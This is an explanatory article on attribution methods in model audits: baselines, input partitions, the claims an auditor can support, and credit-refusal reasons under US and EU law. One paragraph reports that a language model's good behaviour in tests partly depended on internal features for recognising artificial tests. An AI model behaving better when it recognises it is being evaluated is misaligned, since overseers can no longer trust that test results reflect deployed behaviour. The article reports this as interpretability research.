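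The results still depend on the baseline. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried to remove regions from their radar images by adding random noise, but the network then identified those regions as water, whatever they had originally shown. Keep-only tests have a similar problem because nearly all the image is artificial. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may identify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. They found it safer to restore regions onto a blurred version of the image, which creates fewer sharp edges.

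The results also depend on the outline of the removed region. If it is too tight, enough of a code may remain for the network to recognise it. An analyst can check for this by repeating the test with a wider margin. The analyst can also remove regions of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. If that has a similar effect, the network is probably reacting to the hole rather than to the loss of the code.

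### What the remedies cost

The table compares the remedies for one photograph. The figure for the sensitivity report assumes 20 partitions and 1,000 queries for each.

| Remedy | Queries | What the analyst still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and keep-only | 4, including the original and blank images | Region and baseline |
| Owen values on a tree | 100 to 1,000 in Rashid and colleagues' tests | Tree and baseline |
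| RISE | 4,000 in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* | Mask size, share visible and baseline |
| XRAI | Two runs of integrated gradients | Segmentation algorithm and scales |
| Sensitivity report with LIME | 20,000 | List of partitions and baseline |

Integrated gradients let the analyst produce a sensitivity report with much less computation, because the same pixel scores can be added up under 100 partitions as easily as under one. However, the report then shows only the effect of grouping those scores differently, not how the model responds when the analyst removes the regions.

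With masking methods, a full report probably takes too many model queries to run on every input. An analyst could run LIME with three or four quite different partitions and list every region that ranks near the top in any of them. Removal and keep-only tests on ten such regions would add only 20 queries, plus the original and blank images. This can still miss a cue that doesn't rank near the top under any of the partitions, as happened with SLIC on some of the identification codes, so the partitions should differ in the size and shape of their regions.

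## What may an audit claim on the strength of an attribution?

An audit report turns an attribution, which is a list of scores, into a claim about the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the scores alone do not determine what that claim should be. If an attribution highlights one patch of a photograph, a reader could conclude that the output would change without the patch, or that the patch alone would be enough to produce the output. There are published tests for both readings, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two kinds of test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

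Auditors therefore need to decide what they are claiming before they can judge the evidence. Four kinds of claim cover most of what they might want to report:

| Claim | How another partition can overturn it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used this region here | The credit belongs to something else in the same unit | Removing exactly that region, keeping only that region, and removing similar regions for comparison |
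| This was the main reason | Merging or splitting units changes which one ranks first | The same unit ranks first under several partitions and baselines |
| This group of features matters more than that one | Regrouping the other features changes both scores | The first group has the larger effect whatever else is present |
| The model does not use this feature | Smaller or larger units reveal an effect that was hidden | Changing the feature on many inputs makes no difference |

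### Claims of use

An audit can claim that a model used part of an input if it finds one case where changing only that part changes the output. Suppose an auditor replaces the identification code on a scanned invoice and leaves everything else alone. If the output changes, it depended on the code. This result holds however the rest of the page is divided, because the test didn't involve dividing it.

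A unit's high attribution score is weaker evidence that every feature in it matters. In the four-feature model, *d* has no effect on the output but can belong to a unit that scores 1/2. Removing *d* alone would reveal this in one extra query.

The auditor should still remove similar areas elsewhere for comparison and test the code alone. Even then, a drop in the output doesn't show which property of the code mattered. The auditor could replace the code with one from a budget and see whether the network now labels the invoice a budget. If it does, the network was probably using the code's content and not just the presence of ink.

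This test covered only one page, so to claim that the network relies on codes in general, the auditor would have to repeat it on a random sample of pages and report how often the output changed. Testing only the pages where the code scored highest would exaggerate that reliance.

### Claims of rank

"This was the main reason" and "this group matters more than that one" are both claims about rank. They are harder to support because a unit's rank depends on other units' scores as well as its own.

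Suppose a lender's model adds 0.4 to an applicant's risk score for late payments, and adds 1 if a short credit history, a high card balance and a low credit limit occur together. If the lender treats the four inputs as separate units when attributing the score, late payments rank first with 0.4 and the other three get 1/3 each. If the lender merges balance and limit into one unit, short history rises to 1/2 and overtakes late payments, even though both of those inputs are defined as before.

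*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) puts card balance, limit and utilisation (balance divided by limit) in one unit. This merger is sensible because replacing one without the others would create a record that no applicant could have. But it can also change the order of two reasons unrelated to cards.

Some rankings are safe from this. The difference between the Shapley values of two units *A* and *B* is

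$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup A)-v(S\cup B)\bigr]$$

where *n* is the number of units and *S* runs over every set of the other *n* − 2. The fractions are all positive. So if having *A* without *B* always gives at least as high an output as having *B* without *A*, whatever else is present, *A* scores at least as high as *B* under every partition that keeps both as units.

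Late payments and a short history fail this check. With nothing else present, late payments add 0.4 to the model's output and a short history adds 0. With a high balance and a low limit also present, late payments still add 0.4, but a short history adds 1. If the model also added 0.3 for recent credit inquiries regardless of the other inputs, late payments would pass the check against inquiries, and no regrouping of the other columns could rank inquiries above late payments.

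With many features, an auditor can't check every combination but can sample some and report how often each unit ranked higher. A mixed result shows that another partition might reverse the ranking, but does not prove that one would.

Changing the baseline can also change the main reason, even when the partition stays fixed. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a payment long overdue) and a card utilisation of 53%. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the applicant's higher risk score. When they compared the applicant with people who had narrowly passed despite similar delinquencies, and whose average utilisation was 27%, utilisation contributed most. Both answers are correct, so a claim about the main reason must include the comparison group.

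### Claims of absence

A low score is poor evidence that a model ignores a feature. In the first version of "The film was not good", "good" has a Shapley value of 0 because its effects in the two orders cancel out. Yet removing it from the full sentence changes the output from 3 to 1.

The baseline can hide a feature in a different way. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network to predict a sum of four terms, one of which was the value of a feature that averaged 2. In a typical case, integrated gradients gave this feature a score of about 2 with a baseline of zero, but the score would be about 0 with the average as the baseline, although the network adds the feature in the same way.

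Duplicates can also distort attributions. If two columns record the same delinquency, leave-one-out can score both at zero, as it can when an answer appears twice in a text, while Shapley values divide the credit between them. Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, an overview from J.P. Morgan, warn that identical columns can look less important than they are for this reason. Merging the duplicates would reveal their full effect. In other cases the unit is already too large, and splitting it would reveal opposite effects that had cancelled out.

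An audit can prove that a model uses a feature by finding a single combination of the other features in which that feature changes the output. It can claim that the model does not use the feature only if this happens in no combination, and with 20 other features there are about a million combinations for each input and baseline.

Auditors can make a narrower but still useful claim without using attribution. Suppose they change the recorded sex of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, one at a time, and the model's decision never changes. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the change would affect the decision for fewer than about 0.1% of applicants. This result applies only to applicants like those in the sample, and the model could still infer an applicant's sex from other columns, such as occupation.

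Claims about learned features in language models have the same structure. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic described internal features associated with recognising artificial tests. When its researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. That result supports a claim of use, that the model's good behaviour partly depended on those features. A claim that a model has no feature for recognising tests would be much weaker, because a dictionary can lack a feature that the model represents. For example, the smallest GPT-2 dictionary lacked a feature for "make sure".

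### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

These distinctions matter most where the law requires someone to give reasons. When a US lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to a statement of the principal reasons. In its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The rules do not fix the number of reasons, though the CFPB says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

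The official interpretation does not specify what counts as one factor. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the law does not clearly define a principal reason either. The regulation's sample form offers some guidance, but its examples differ in scope. "Length of employment" could be a single column, while "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" combines two.

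This vagueness mattered less for traditional scorecards, which give points for each characteristic and add them up. Each row was an obvious factor, and merging two rows added their points. Modern credit models can contain interactions, so a group's score need not equal the sum of its columns' scores.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for such models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It compares a refused applicant with an approved reference, calculates Shapley values for the difference, and names the factors with the largest values. For one applicant, the age of the credit record accounted for about 60% of the difference, and inquiries in the past 12 months for about 31%. The model also had a column for inquiries in the past 24 months, and the paper acknowledges that the 12-month column may have scored higher only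 because the two are strongly correlated. The final explanation sensibly gives just "number of inquiries" as a reason, but somebody had to decide to combine the two columns.

Shanklin and colleagues use an invented applicant to show how the choice of reasons can go wrong. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The first row of the table shows their result for a notice that names two reasons. The other rows regroup the same numbers, and the last assumes that 30-day and 90-day late payments add 1.5 each.

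| Factors | Scores | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate factors | Late payments 3, inquiries 2.5, history 2, utilisation 2 | Late payments and inquiries |
| History and utilisation as one factor | History with utilisation 4, late payments 3, inquiries 2.5 | History with utilisation, and late payments |
| Late payments as two factors | Inquiries 2.5, history 2, utilisation 2, late payments 1.5 and 1.5 | Inquiries, and either history or utilisation |

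Every row has the same model, applicant and refusal. In the last row, the notice omits late payments, although they raised the risk score more than inquiries did. A lender could argue that each version lists the factors with the highest scores, but the three can hardly all satisfy the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

Shanklin and colleagues object to the first version because the applicant could remove the whole effect of 4 by correcting either the history or the utilisation. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But they don't recommend ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a model imposes a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit.

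Merging columns also makes an attribution less specific. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a high score for their card unit does not show whether the lender should name a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The group's score is easier to defend than three separate ones, but less useful to someone who wants to know what to fix.

The rules also leave the choice of comparison group open. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, a comparison with all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know how they fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo paper uses a more favourable reference in its illustration, but its method would also work with one close to the pass mark.

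The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 saying that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons, and a second circular on the subject in 2023. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the act and the official interpretation still stand, so lenders have the same duty as before but less official explanation of it.

A further rule change, which took effect on 21 July 2026, eliminated the "effects test", according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The duty to give reasons remains, as does the ban on treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. A lender's claim that its model "does not use race" may therefore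 matter more than before, although it is a claim of absence.

### Explanation rights in the European Union

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like "principal reasons", the phrase "main elements" does not specify the units an explanation should use.

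It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act shortly before then. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements, so the postponement may not cover it directly. But the right applies only to systems that the act classifies as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no practical effect until the classification rules apply.

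People in the EU already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

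The ruling doesn't specify units either, but it suggests that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is close to a direct test and avoids some of the problems with attribution scores. For example, the statement "With no missed payments, you would have been accepted" does not depend on how the company groups the other columns. The company still has to choose which data to vary, and whether to vary them one at a time or together.

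### Are attributions fit for disputes?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case against them. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, such as a refused applicant challenging a bank. Everyone in a cooperative setting wants the most informative explanation, but in the adversarial example the bank produces the explanation and has an interest in making its decision hard to contest.

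Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so when a bank explains its decision to an applicant, nobody can show that it chose the wrong reason. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the people with whom it compares the applicant, and which of several equally accurate models to use. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but the explanations for the same prediction could differ. In another experiment, they trained one classifier on correct labels and another on random labels, and the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

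The bank can also choose the input partition, and its choice is easy to defend because almost any grouping of columns sounds reasonable. Hwang and colleagues showed that even the choice of age buckets can make age look less important. Suppose 70% of reasonable partitions would put age among the listed reasons. If the results were independent, a bank that tried five partitions would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of finding at least one that leaves age out. Real partitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the bank could also try more than five.

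Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This is a powerful argument against relying on explanations from an interested party, but a weaker one against the examiner's own use of attribution. They acknowledge that an examiner's tests might resemble some explanation methods, and say that what matters is who designs and runs them. An auditor could use attributions to find suspicious regions or columns, then base the findings on direct tests.

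The applicant can't query the model and has only the notice. Shanklin and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that the setting can justify some choices, such as a reference near the pass mark, and that reporting each choice with its justification lets others challenge it. Hwang and colleagues similarly call for guidelines to keep data representation from unduly influencing reported importance.

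If a bank only had to disclose its partition, it could try many and describe only the one it liked. Fixing the protocol in advance would prevent this, provided the bank had not already tested it on past applicants. A regulator could therefore set the groups, the reference and the number of reasons for a whole class of loans, which would also make notices from different banks easier to compare. The bank would still control the model and could choose one whose explanations look better, so the regulator would also need to run direct tests on a sample of decisions.

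Full disclosure also carries a risk. Chen and Storchan warn that people who collect enough detailed explanations can work out parts of a confidential model. A bank could instead give the details to an auditor who is bound to secrecy, much as disputed trade secrets go to a court or authority under the EU court's ruling.

I would not call the two positions equally strong in every setting, but they conflict less than they seem to.

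Bordt and colleagues' objection applies fully when the bank chooses the protocol after seeing the results, but it is much weaker when someone else sets the protocol in advance and checks the findings by changing the model's inputs.

### An audit statement, rewritten

Suppose an auditor of a document classifier writes: "The network classified this page as an invoice because of its identification code." The sentence could be a claim of use or a claim about the main reason, and it gives a reader no way to check either. Here is a better version, with invented figures:

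> The network used the identification code when it classified this page as an invoice. The auditors divided the page into 46 units: 30 boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text, and a 4-by-4 grid for the rest of the page. They chose text boxes because they suspected that the network relied on printed codes, and they fixed this partition, the baseline and the number of queries before calculating any scores. The only other partitions they tried were a grid of 64 squares, 50 superpixels and 200 superpixels. The unit containing most of the code ranked 1st with text boxes, 2nd with the grid of 64 squares, 4th with 50 superpixels and 31st with 200. Repeated runs on the same partition moved it by at most three places. Covering the whole code with the page's background colour lowered the probability of "invoice" from 0.93 to 0.52, while covering each of 20 other printed areas of the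 same size lowered it by at most 0.07. With only the code visible, the probability was 0.61, compared with 0.08 for a blank page. The auditors do not claim that the code was the main reason, because they did not test larger areas, such as the table of prices. They tested one page, so they cannot say how often the network relies on such codes.

The range from 1st to 31st in the code's rank would seriously weaken a claim that the code is the main reason for the model's output. It does little to weaken the claim that the model uses the code, which rests on the results of covering the code and of showing it alone. The low rank with 200 superpixels is still worth reporting, because other auditors could miss the code if they used only small superpixels.
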